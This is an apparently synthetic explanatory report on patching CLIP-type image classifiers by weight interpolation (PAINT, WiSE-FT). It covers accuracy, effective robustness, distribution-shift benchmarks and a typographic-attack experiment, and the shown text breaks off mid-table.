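# Patching image classifiers by weight interpolation: effects on accuracy and robustness under distribution shift

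## Image classifiers, fine-tuning and distribution shift

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfinch" or "police van". Modern classifiers are neural networks, and people who have a good one often want it to do something more, such as read house numbers or handle snow. Further training usually adds the new ability but makes the network somewhat worse at its old tasks. Weight interpolation limits this loss by averaging the numbers that define the network before and after the change, which takes little compute. Whether the averaged network also handles blurred, noisy or otherwise unusual pictures well depends heavily on what it is compared with.

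### Weights, fine-tuning and editing

A neural network computes its answer in a sequence of layers. In the simplest design, layer *l* multiplies its input by a table of numbers W_l, called weights, and then applies a fixed non-linear function σ to every entry of the result, so that f_l(x) = σ(W_l x). Training runs the network on labelled images, measures its errors with a loss function, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

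Pretraining is the first round of training. It uses a large, general collection of images and takes a lot of computation. For image classifiers, that collection has long been ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller set of images chosen for a particular purpose. It can change every weight in the network or only those of the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of an image into a score for each class.

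Ordinary fine-tuning computes the loss only on the new images, so weights that mattered for the old task can change, and accuracy on that task falls. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Model editing aims for a smaller, targeted change that needs little computation and few new examples. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) worked with VGG16, an ImageNet classifier that had trouble with vehicles on snowy roads. They pasted snow texture over the road in a single photograph of a police van, then picked one layer of the network to edit. The layer's input at the snowy patch is k\*, and its output at the same patch in the unaltered photograph is v\*. The edit changes the layer's weights from W to W′ so that k\* produces something close to v\*, while changing the layer's outputs for other inputs as little as possible. The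 later layers then receive roughly what they would have received for bare road.

The method needed only one edited picture to lower the error rate on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. The side effects appeared small. Accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images.

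That check used ordinary photographs. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, pointed out that most research on edited models had tested them only on such images, and asked how an edit affects accuracy on other kinds of picture. In this report, the *original model* is the pretrained network before any change, with weights θ0. The *edited model* is the same network after fine-tuning or a one-layer rewrite, with weights θ1. A *blended model* has weights between θ0 and θ1. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on ordinary, unaltered test images, usually ImageNet's.

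### CLIP, a classifier for any list of classes

Much of the work on blending starts from CLIP, an OpenAI model that Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. CLIP has an image encoder g, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder h, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in practice) and adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of the N true pairs point in similar directions and those of the N² − N mismatched pairs point in different directions.

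The model can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. We write a caption for each of the k classes, such as "A photo of a goldfinch", and the text encoder converts the captions into vectors h(s_1), …, h(s_k). The predicted class for an image x is the one whose caption vector has the largest similarity ⟨g(x), h(s_j)⟩ with the image vector g(x). The matrix with the caption vectors as its columns serves as the last layer of an ordinary classifier.

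CLIP needs only the names of the classes to form a last layer for them, whereas an ordinary ImageNet network has 1,000 fixed outputs and can't classify house numbers, for example. Patching CLIP for a new task therefore starts from a model that can already make predictions on that task, and whose weights can be blended with the fine-tuned ones.

The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its labelled training images, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all of them. But CLIP does poorly on some other tasks, and people want to improve its accuracy on these by patching. Radford and colleagues found it weak on satellite images, German traffic signs, counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car. Brown and colleagues note that on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it did worse than logistic regression on the raw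 pixels.

### Corrupted images and natural shifts

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides these shifts into synthetic and natural ones. Synthetic shifts come from altering existing images to test robustness, while natural shifts come from differences in how people made or collected unaltered images.

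ImageNet-C is the standard synthetic test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, and added one extra type for each of the four families:

| Family | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
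| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Every corruption type comes at five severities, so the 15 main types give 75 altered versions of each photograph. The changes can be hard to notice at severity 1 and can hide the object at severity 5. The extra types let researchers tune a method without exposing it to the main types. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the main types because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is.

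ImageNet-C scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers use different metrics and different sets of corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich scored models by their errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network, whereas Brown and colleagues report plain accuracy. *SwordBench* (2026) uses all 19 corruption types but leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible.

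Five natural shifts recur in the literature on blending:

- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh test set whose makers followed ImageNet's original collection procedure closely; *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) still found accuracy drops of 11% to 14%.
- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 artistic renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes.
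- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), has 7,500 real photographs, selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ObjectNet, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, has 50,000 photographs of objects that workers posed at home with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints; 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's.

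A model's robustness to one kind of shift, synthetic or natural, is weak evidence of its robustness to the other. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found little or no transfer from synthetic to natural robustness. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet with CLIP's version of the same architecture. The CLIP version scored lower on ImageNet (62.3% against 76.2%) but far higher on ImageNet-R (68.0% against 37.7%). On synthetic shifts and deliberate attacks, however, CLIP models did worse than their ImageNet-trained counterparts, by 11.8% on average.

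### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on a shifted test set mixes two things together. A classifier that is better on clean images is usually better on shifted ones too, without being robust in any interesting sense. Taori and colleagues proposed *effective robustness* to separate the two. In the notation of Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, the effective robustness of a model f is

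ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f)).

Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted test set, and Acc_ref is accuracy on the reference set, here clean ImageNet. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary classifier with that clean accuracy. To estimate β, Taori and colleagues plotted shifted accuracy against clean accuracy for 78 standard ImageNet models and fitted a line. They first rescaled both axes with the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the trend nearly straight. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

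Each test set needs its own β. The line fits ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly. For ImageNet-A it bends sharply, because the dataset was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, and models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance.

In an invented example, ordinary classifiers with clean accuracies of 70%, 74% and 76% score 50%, 56% and 59% on a shifted test set. These shifted accuracies are three values of β. An original model with 76% clean accuracy and 63% shifted accuracy then has ρ = 63 − 59 = 4 percentage points.

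Fine-tuning can lower ρ while raising clean accuracy. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new last layer to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training set, clean accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over seven natural shifts fell slightly. Accuracy improved on ImageNet-V2 but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. Since β rises with clean accuracy, CLIP lost most of its effective robustness.

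The size of the loss depends on the model and the images used for fine-tuning. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned models on one ImageNet variant at a time and tested them on the others. CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion images, began with the highest average accuracy on the shifted sets, but after fine-tuning on small datasets they fell below models with much smaller pretraining sets. Some fine-tuning runs caused no loss. For a network pretrained only on ImageNet, fine-tuning on ImageNet-Sketch raised average accuracy on the other variants by 4.4 points, while fine-tuning on ImageNet-A lowered it by 4.0.

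### Two baselines for "improves robustness"

Suppose someone fine-tunes the invented model to classify traffic signs, then blends the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The table continues the example, again with invented numbers.

| Invented example | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | β | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 63% | 59% | +4 |
| Edited model | 70% | 47% | 50% | −3 |
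| Blended model | 74% | 59% | 56% | +3 |

The blend's accuracy on shifted images is 12 points higher than the edited model's but 4 points lower than the original model's. Its effective robustness is 6 points higher than the edited model's and 1 point lower than the original's. Blending therefore recovered three quarters of the shifted accuracy lost in the edit, but it did not improve on the original model. The blend's positive ρ does not show such an improvement either. It means only that the blend does better on shifted images than an ordinary classifier with 74% clean accuracy, and the original model was already ahead of ordinary classifiers.

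Both comparisons are legitimate. A user who needs the model to recognise traffic signs will choose between the edited model and the blend, so the 12-point difference is relevant to them. The 4-point loss is relevant to someone deciding whether to patch at all. "More robust" is therefore ambiguous unless the author states which comparison is meant. Taori and colleagues' second measure, *relative robustness*, does not remove the ambiguity. It subtracts the shifted accuracy of the model "without the intervention", and with a blend the intervention could be the averaging alone or the edit and the averaging together.

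Brown and colleagues define the "original task OOD penalty" (OOD stands for out-of-distribution) as the edited model's accuracy on shifted images of the original task minus the original model's accuracy on the same images. A loss of accuracy therefore gives a negative penalty. In the example, the penalty is −16 points for the edited model, and the same subtraction gives −4 points for the blend.

### Is ImageNet-C still unfamiliar?

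Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for networks that had never trained on its corruptions. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably trained on many grainy, blurred and badly compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that for such models most of ImageNet-C is no longer a distribution shift. They searched LAION-400M, an open collection of web images, for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar images. Current models had similarly high scores on ImageNet-C, but their scores varied widely on six new, highly artificial distortions that Li, Klein and colleagues designed, such as mosaics built from other pictures. They also computed the FID, a distance between two image collections in a network's feature space, which was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and the new distortions.

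The look-alikes are the most direct evidence here. Li and colleagues acknowledge that high scores could also come from a real ability to generalise, and the FID shows only that one test set is further away than another. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training images, so the argument for that model relies on an analogy with LAION.

There is also evidence that exposure explains only part of CLIP's robustness. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested a CLIP model whose training images were no closer to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet's own are. An ordinary classifier at that level would score roughly 14% on the sketches, and the CLIP model scored about 30 points higher. This result may not carry over to noise and blur. Language does not seem to explain the rest of the robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive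 Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), CLIP models were no more robust to natural shifts than ordinary classifiers trained on the same images.

Familiar corruptions can still hurt performance. SwordBench found that Gaussian noise noticeably hurts CLIP from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) attributed much of CLIP's weakness against Gaussian noise to the constants that rescale pixel values before the image enters the network. A model can also become familiar with corruptions without web data. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison, a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 66.5% on ImageNet-C, against 63.0% for the LAION-2B model. They attributed the higher score to the ImageNet-21K model's training, which already included changes in brightness and contrast.

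ImageNet-C is therefore probably a poor test of how CLIP handles images unlike those in its pretraining data. It is still a fair test of an edit's effects, because the original, edited and blended models share the same pretraining and are tested on the same images. But a drop on ImageNet-C after an edit may only mean that the model has lost some of its learned ability to handle corruptions, and a blend that restores the score may only recover that ability.

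## Fine-tuning the whole network and blending it with the original: PAINT

In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested how far simple averaging can limit the forgetting that fine-tuning causes in CLIP, an open-vocabulary model (one that accepts any list of classes). The *patching task* is the task that needs improving, and a *supported task* is one on which the model already does well and must not get worse. Their method, PAINT (Patching with Interpolation), fine-tunes the model on the patching task and then takes a weighted average of the fine-tuned and original weights.

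### The two steps

The last layer consists of the caption vectors for the patching task's classes, as in zero-shot classification. Ilharco and colleagues freeze this layer, so training changes only the image encoder. For each training image x, the optimiser adjusts the encoder's weights to move the image vector g(x) towards the correct caption vector and away from the others.

PAINT fine-tunes the network for 2,000 steps of 128 images each. It uses AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with a weight decay of 0.1. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rises to 0.00001 over the first 200 steps and then falls along a cosine curve. The network processes 256,000 images in total, which is about 76 passes through the smallest of the nine training sets (3,384 images) but fewer than five through MNIST (55,000 images). Pretraining the largest CLIP model in the study took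 around 10,000 times more computation than this fine-tuning.

PAINT adds no task-specific weights, whereas fine-tuning more usually adds a new last layer for the task and trains that too. A layer trained to score ten digits can't score dog breeds, and the original model may have no matching layer to blend it with. PAINT leaves the text encoder unchanged, so the encoder can still produce a last layer for any list of classes, and both the fine-tuned and the blended model can use that layer. On the three tasks they checked, Ilharco and colleagues found that freezing the layer made a negligible difference to accuracy. They also found that training the text encoder helped when the task was to answer questions about images.

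In the second step, every weight in the blended model is a weighted average of its values in the other two models:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1.

If a weight is 0.20 in the original model and 0.24 in the edited model, it is 0.21 in the blend at α = 0.25. The blend is a single network of the original size and takes no longer to run.

Ilharco and colleagues choose the α with the highest average accuracy on held-out images from the patching and supported tasks. This requires labelled images from at least one supported task, but none of the pretraining data. Wortsman and colleagues had already used the same kind of blend in WiSE-FT to protect accuracy on shifted versions of the fine-tuning task, whereas PAINT is meant to protect accuracy on other tasks.

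### Results on nine patching tasks

Ilharco and colleagues chose their tasks from those Radford and colleagues had used to test CLIP. They compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe, a new last layer trained on the task's images on top of CLIP's unchanged features. For patching tasks, they used nine tasks on which the probe was more than 10 points better. The supported tasks were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 and STL-10, with ImageNet as the main one.

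The models were mostly vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square tiles and process them together. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are "base" models with tiles 32 and 16 pixels wide, and ViT-L/14 is a "large" model with 14-pixel tiles. The table gives the results for ViT-L/14, whose original ImageNet accuracy was 75.5%.

| Patching task | Task accuracy, original | Task accuracy, α = 0.5 | Task accuracy, edited | ImageNet, α = 0.5 | ImageNet, edited |
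|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (car models) | 77.8% | 91.6% | 92.8% | 75.2% | 73.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 55.4% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 75.3% | 72.3% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 60.2% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 74.9% | 70.5% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 50.6% | 98.4% | 99.3% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| KITTI (distance to the nearest car) | 25.9% | 80.6% | 86.4% | 75.2% | 73.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 75.2% | 72.9% |
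| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 71.0% | 96.2% | 96.9% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| SUN397 (places) | 68.3% | 80.6% | 82.4% | 75.7% | 72.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 58.6% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 75.3% | 72.6% |

At α = 0.5, accuracy on the patching tasks is 12 to 55 points higher than the original model's. Ilharco and colleagues report that choosing α separately for each task raises accuracy by 15 to 60 points over the original model and lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

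Blending had little ImageNet accuracy to recover for ViT-L/14, because fine-tuning had lowered it by only 1.7 to 5.0 points. The drop was much larger for ViT-B/32, whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 39.1% after fine-tuning on traffic signs. At α = 0.5, the blend scored 60.0% on ImageNet, regaining 20.9 of the 24.3 lost points. On the signs it scored 96.8%, which is 1.7 points below the fine-tuned model's 98.5% but well above the original model's 32.4%.

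A small α is sometimes enough to improve accuracy on the new task without reducing it on another. An online demonstration by Ilharco and colleagues lets users vary α for a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on MNIST. Fine-tuning lowers the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 89.7% to 42.9%. At α = 0.25, CIFAR-10 accuracy is back at 89.7%, and MNIST accuracy is 95.7%, up from 48.3% in the original model.

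A few blends score slightly higher than the original model on ImageNet. The largest gain for ViT-L/14 is 0.4 points, from a SUN397 patch at α = 0.3. This gain is too small to count as a second benefit of the patch.

A patch could also preserve accuracy on ImageNet but reduce it on everything else, so Ilharco and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the other four supported tasks and got similar results. Choosing α with the "wrong" supported task lowered the average accuracy on patching and supported tasks by at most 1.3 points, and usually by much less. This is good evidence that α does not need retuning for each ordinary image collection, but weak evidence about noisy or blurred photographs, because all five collections consist of ordinary ones.

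The one-point limit on the ImageNet loss probably also depends on the short training run. *On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning* (2026) applied PAINT to a CLIP model of similar size, fine-tuned on the satellite images of BigEarthNet-S2. The training was longer and was not limited to the image encoder, and ImageNet accuracy fell by more than one point even at low values of α. Because both the length and the scope of the training changed, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

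Blending still helps with newer models. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a larger CLIP-type model on CUB-200, a bird photograph dataset. On one accuracy measure, a blend at α = 0.5 scored 82.3% on a held-out bird dataset, compared with 71.6% for the fine-tuned model, and lost nothing on CUB-200. This 10.7-point gain over the fine-tuned model comes from a single training run.

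### Accuracy distance to optimal

A single α has to serve both tasks, and the best value for one is rarely the best for the other. Ilharco and colleagues measure the cost of this compromise with the *accuracy distance to optimal*. Write S(α) for the blend's accuracy on the supported task and P(α) for its accuracy on the patching task. The distance is

½ [max S(α) + max P(α)] − ½ max [S(α) + P(α)],

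where each maximum is over all values of α from 0 to 1. The first half of the formula allows a different α for each task, as if the user kept two specialised models. The second half requires the same α for both. A distance of zero means that one blend does as well as the two specialised models.

Their results for traffic signs give an example:

| Patching on traffic signs | Best ImageNet accuracy | Best sign accuracy | Average of the two | Best average with one α | Distance |
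|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 98.6% | 81.0% | 78.4% (α = 0.5) | 2.6 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.6% | 99.3% | 87.45% | 87.0% (α = 0.6) | 0.45 points |

The specialised models lie on the same line between θ0 and θ1, so the measure can't detect a weakness that every model on the line shares. It also gives a point of accuracy on ImageNet the same weight as one on the patching task. Someone who can't accept any loss on ImageNet will want a smaller α than the one that gives the best average.

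### Model size and architecture

Averaged over the nine tasks, the distance to optimal shrank as the models grew. Ilharco and colleagues explain this by saying that a larger network can fit new images with smaller changes to its weights, so it forgets less.

Their measurements fit this explanation. They treated all the weights of each network as one long vector and found that the angle between the original and edited vectors was about one degree, and smaller for larger models. They also compared the outputs of the two networks' last layers on images from the supported task, and the similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment, rose with model size. These are correlations across three models, and "size" means the computation needed per image. The two base models have almost the same number of weights and differ mainly in how finely they divide the image.

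Architecture mattered more than size. Ilharco and colleagues also patched four of CLIP's ResNets, an older convolutional design that applies the same small filters across the whole image. The distance to optimal was more than ten points for some of these, but never much above three for the ViTs. Larger ResNets were again easier to patch. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that linear interpolation works so well because of vision transformers and large-scale pretraining, but they did not vary the architecture and the pretraining data separately.

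PAINT also works without CLIP. Ilharco and colleagues took three ViTs trained only on ImageNet, added ten outputs for the digits with weights initialized to zero, and fine-tuned the whole network on MNIST. After blending, all three scored over 99% on MNIST and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet. Here the patch does add weights for the new task, because a classifier with fixed outputs can't otherwise label digits.

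### Other ways to limit forgetting

We could also limit forgetting during training. Early stopping ends fine-tuning before the weights move far. Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared distance from the original weights. A smaller learning rate makes each adjustment smaller. Each setting of these methods gives one model, with one combination of supported and patching accuracy.

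Ilharco and colleagues plotted these combinations for SUN397, EuroSAT and MNIST, next to the curve that blending traces as α goes from 0 to 1. The best models from the other methods lay on or close to the curve, so blending does not beat a well-chosen stopping point or penalty by much, if at all. Its advantage is that one fine-tuning run gives the whole curve, while the alternatives need a new run for each setting, or at least many saved versions of the model from one run.

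Some more elaborate methods did better than PAINT on some tasks. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes most heavily in the weights that mattered most for pretraining. It was slightly better than PAINT on MNIST and EuroSAT and worse on SUN397. It needs some of the pretraining data to identify those weights, so Ilharco and colleagues had to test it on an open copy of CLIP. "Learning without forgetting" adds a loss term meant to preserve the original model's behaviour. PAINT matched or beat it on all three tasks, and blending a model trained this way with the original improved the results further.

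Another alternative is continued training on the pretraining data and the new task together. This outperformed PAINT on a small CLIP model that Ilharco and colleagues had pretrained themselves with batches of 512 images. On a much better model, pretrained on LAION-400M with batches of about 32,000, PAINT did as well as joint training or better. Continuing to pretrain that model with small batches lowered its ImageNet accuracy even when the new task had no weight in the loss.

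### Patching several tasks

Ilharco and colleagues tested three ways to patch one model for all nine tasks:

- *Joint patching* merges the training images of all the tasks, fine-tunes once and blends once.
- *Sequential patching* handles one task at a time. The blend from each round becomes the original model for the next.
- *Parallel patching* fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each task and combines them all: θ = (1 − Σα_i)θ0 + Σα_iθ1^(i), where θ1^(i) is the model edited for task i.

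The reported *combined accuracy* gives half the weight to the supported task, ImageNet, and splits the other half among the nine patching tasks. The ranges for sequential patching cover three task orders.

| Strategy | ViT-B/32, combined | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-L/14, combined | ViT-L/14, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 63.4% | 68.0% | 75.5% |
| Parallel | 62.5% | 60.1% | 77.2% | 75.1% |
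| Sequential | 65.4–66.4% | 55.0–56.3% | 80.1–80.9% | 73.1–73.5% |
| Joint | 74.1% | 61.5% | 83.8% | 75.2% |
| A separate model for each task | 76.1% | 63.4% | 84.4% | 75.5% |

Joint patching is nearly as accurate as keeping ten specialised models, with a difference of only about half a point for ViT-L/14. A jointly patched ViT-B/32 is 6.1 points more accurate than the original ViT-L/14, although the larger model uses 12 times as much computation per image. But joint patching requires the images for every task at once.

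Sequential patching is the realistic choice when new tasks arrive over the years, and blending makes a large difference here. Fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on the nine tasks in turn without blending left its combined accuracy 4.6 points below the original model's, while blending after each round left it about 11 points above. That gain came entirely from the patching tasks, because ImageNet accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points. ViT-L/14 lost 2.0 to 2.4 points on ImageNet. A single patch causes only a small ImageNet loss, but the losses add up over a long series because each round starts from a model that has already lost some accuracy.

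Parallel patching did worst, partly because averaging shrinks each task's weight change. Searching over nine separate coefficients was impractical, so Ilharco and colleagues blended the original model with the plain average of the nine edited ones. Even at α = 1, each task then contributes only a ninth of its weight change. An automatic search for separate coefficients added no more than 0.4 points on average. With only two patching tasks, they could try every combination on a grid. For ViT-B/32 patched on MNIST and EuroSAT, this raised the average accuracy on those two tasks and ImageNet from 78.1% with equal coefficients to 84.3%. A better search could probably improve parallel patching on nine tasks too.

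The task arithmetic method grew out of this work. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) treats the weight change τ = θ1 − θ0 as a vector that users can scale, subtract or add to the vectors of other tasks. With a single task, the formula θ0 + λτ is the PAINT blend with λ in place of α.

### Classes and datasets outside the patch

A patched CLIP model can still classify images into any list of classes, so Ilharco and colleagues could test whether patching on some classes improves accuracy on others. They randomly split each dataset's classes into two halves, patched ViT-L/14 on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen half rose in all nine datasets. The gain over the original model was 19.4 points for traffic signs, 17.0 for KITTI and 7.3 for EuroSAT, but only 0.8 for car models and aerial scenes.

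In a counting test, patching the model on pictures with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects raised its accuracy on pictures with 3, 7 or 10 objects from 59% to over 99%, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The model had to choose only among 3, 7 and 10, which are far apart, so the test is easier than open-ended counting.

Patching on one dataset also raised accuracy on a related dataset in seven of the eight pairs tested. In the eighth, patching on EuroSAT lowered accuracy on RESISC45 by 1.3 points, even though both datasets show the ground from above. These tests are closer to a distribution shift, since some pairs have the same classes but very different images. Patching on MNIST's handwritten digits raised accuracy on SVHN's photographed house numbers from 58.6% to 68.9%. Patching on SVHN itself raises it to about 98%, so the MNIST patch gave only about a quarter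 of that gain. Patching on SVHN raised accuracy on MNIST by 16.8 points.

### Typographic attacks

CLIP learned from images paired with text, and any writing in a picture tends to affect how it classifies the picture. If someone sticks a note with the word "dog" next to a cat, the model may classify the picture as a dog. This is called a typographic attack, and Ilharco and colleagues used it for their most direct test of robustness.

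A program made the training images by printing the name of a randomly chosen wrong class on each of SUN397's photographs of places, at a random position and in varying fonts, sizes and colours. The test set was 110 real photographs of objects, each with a handwritten sticky note naming a different object, including an artichoke labelled "pineapple" and a computer's graphics card labelled "CPU". None of the objects or written words was among SUN397's classes. For each photograph, the model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note.

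Patching ViT-L/14 on the synthetic images raised its accuracy on the real photographs by 41 points over the original model, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. With 110 photographs, 41 points is about 45 of them, far too many to be due to chance. Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack before patching and gained more from patching.

This is a real gain over the original model, but most of it should be attributed to the training images, which contained the same kind of attack. Blending kept the loss of accuracy on ImageNet small. The experiment does not show that averaging weights makes a model robust to a disturbance absent from its training images.

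Later work on typographic attacks has used PAINT for comparison. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) tested it on synthetic attacks in ten datasets, where it raised CLIP's average accuracy from 34.59% to 49.93%. The paper's own method, which adds a learned token to the captions, reached 44.20%. PAINT lowered accuracy on the ordinary versions of the images from 61.55% to 59.63%, while the learned token lowered it to 60.91%. *Dyslexify* (2025) classes PAINT as a defence that relies on fine-tuning, and proposes one that needs no gradients.

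The sticky-note photographs have since become a benchmark. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), an undefended CLIP model scored 63% on them, and two newer defences raised this to 66% and 67%. We can't compare these gains with the 41-point gain in the original experiment, because a model can gain 41 points only if it starts at 59% or lower. The ViT-L/14 used there must have been easier to fool.

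### No test on corrupted images

Ilharco and colleagues ran no tests on ImageNet-C or any other set of noisy, blurred or foggy images, either in the main experiments or in the appendices. They also did not test their blends on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A or the other natural shifts of ImageNet. All the ImageNet figures above are clean accuracies.

A model that loses less than one point of clean accuracy may still lose more on corrupted images. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new last layer to CLIP, clean accuracy and accuracy on shifted images moved in opposite directions. PAINT's rule for choosing α would not detect such a loss, because it relies on held-out images from the supported task, which are also ordinary photographs.

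## Why a blend can beat both models: WiSE-FT and the straight line between weights

WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembling for fine-tuning) applies PAINT's formula to a single task. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs but lowers it on sketches, paintings and unusual views of the same classes. Blending the fine-tuned model with the original CLIP recovers this loss, and the blend often scores higher than both models.

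### Results on five natural shifts of ImageNet

The main experiments use ViT-L/14@336px, a version of CLIP's large vision transformer that takes images 336 pixels wide. Fine-tuning changes every weight in the image encoder and also the last layer of caption vectors, which PAINT keeps frozen. It runs for ten passes through the training images, with a peak learning rate of 0.00003, three times PAINT's. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 for users who know nothing about the shifted images their model will have to classify.

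| Test set | Original model | Edited model | Blend, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

On shifted images, the blend is 8.3 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model and 3.5 points more accurate than the original. Fine-tuning had lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, so more than half of the 8.3-point gain comes from recovering that loss. The gain over the original model is 9.0 points on ImageNet-V2, where fine-tuning alone already helped, but only 0.4 on ImageNet-R.

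The blend is more accurate than the original model under shift, but it probably has less effective robustness. Its clean accuracy is 10.2 points higher, and an ordinary classifier with that much more clean accuracy would also do better on shifted images, probably by more than the blend's 3.5 points.

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller CLIP model, three models trained similarly on image-text pairs (ALIGN and two sizes of BASIC), and a ViT-H/14 trained as an ordinary classifier on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million labelled images. "Shifts" is again the average of the five test sets.

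| Model | ImageNet: original | ImageNet: edited | ImageNet: α = 0.5 | Shifts: original | Shifts: edited | Shifts: α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| ALIGN | 76.4% | 88.2% | 86.3% | 74.6% | 75.0% | 78.4% |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9% | 85.4% | 82.9% | 65.3% | 69.8% | 72.1% |
| BASIC-M | 81.4% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 73.2% | 77.3% |
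| BASIC-L | 85.6% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 84.1% | 76.3% | 83.4% |

On shifted images, four of the five blends beat both their endpoints. The exception is BASIC-L, the best original model of the group, whose blend scores 0.7 points below the original. On ImageNet, three of the blends are slightly worse than their edited models. *OPDArena* (2026) reports similar behavior in language models, where moving the trained weights partway back towards the base model could keep much of the gain on the training task and recover accuracy on other tasks.

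### Six further shifts

Wortsman and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP for other tasks and tested it on six more natural shifts. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are new test sets for CIFAR-10. FMoW has satellite images, and the model is scored on the region of the world where it does worst. iWildCam has photographs of wild animals taken in new places. The last two sets test whether a model classifies neighbouring frames of a video correctly.

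| Shifted test set | Original model | Edited model | Blend, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 93.4% |
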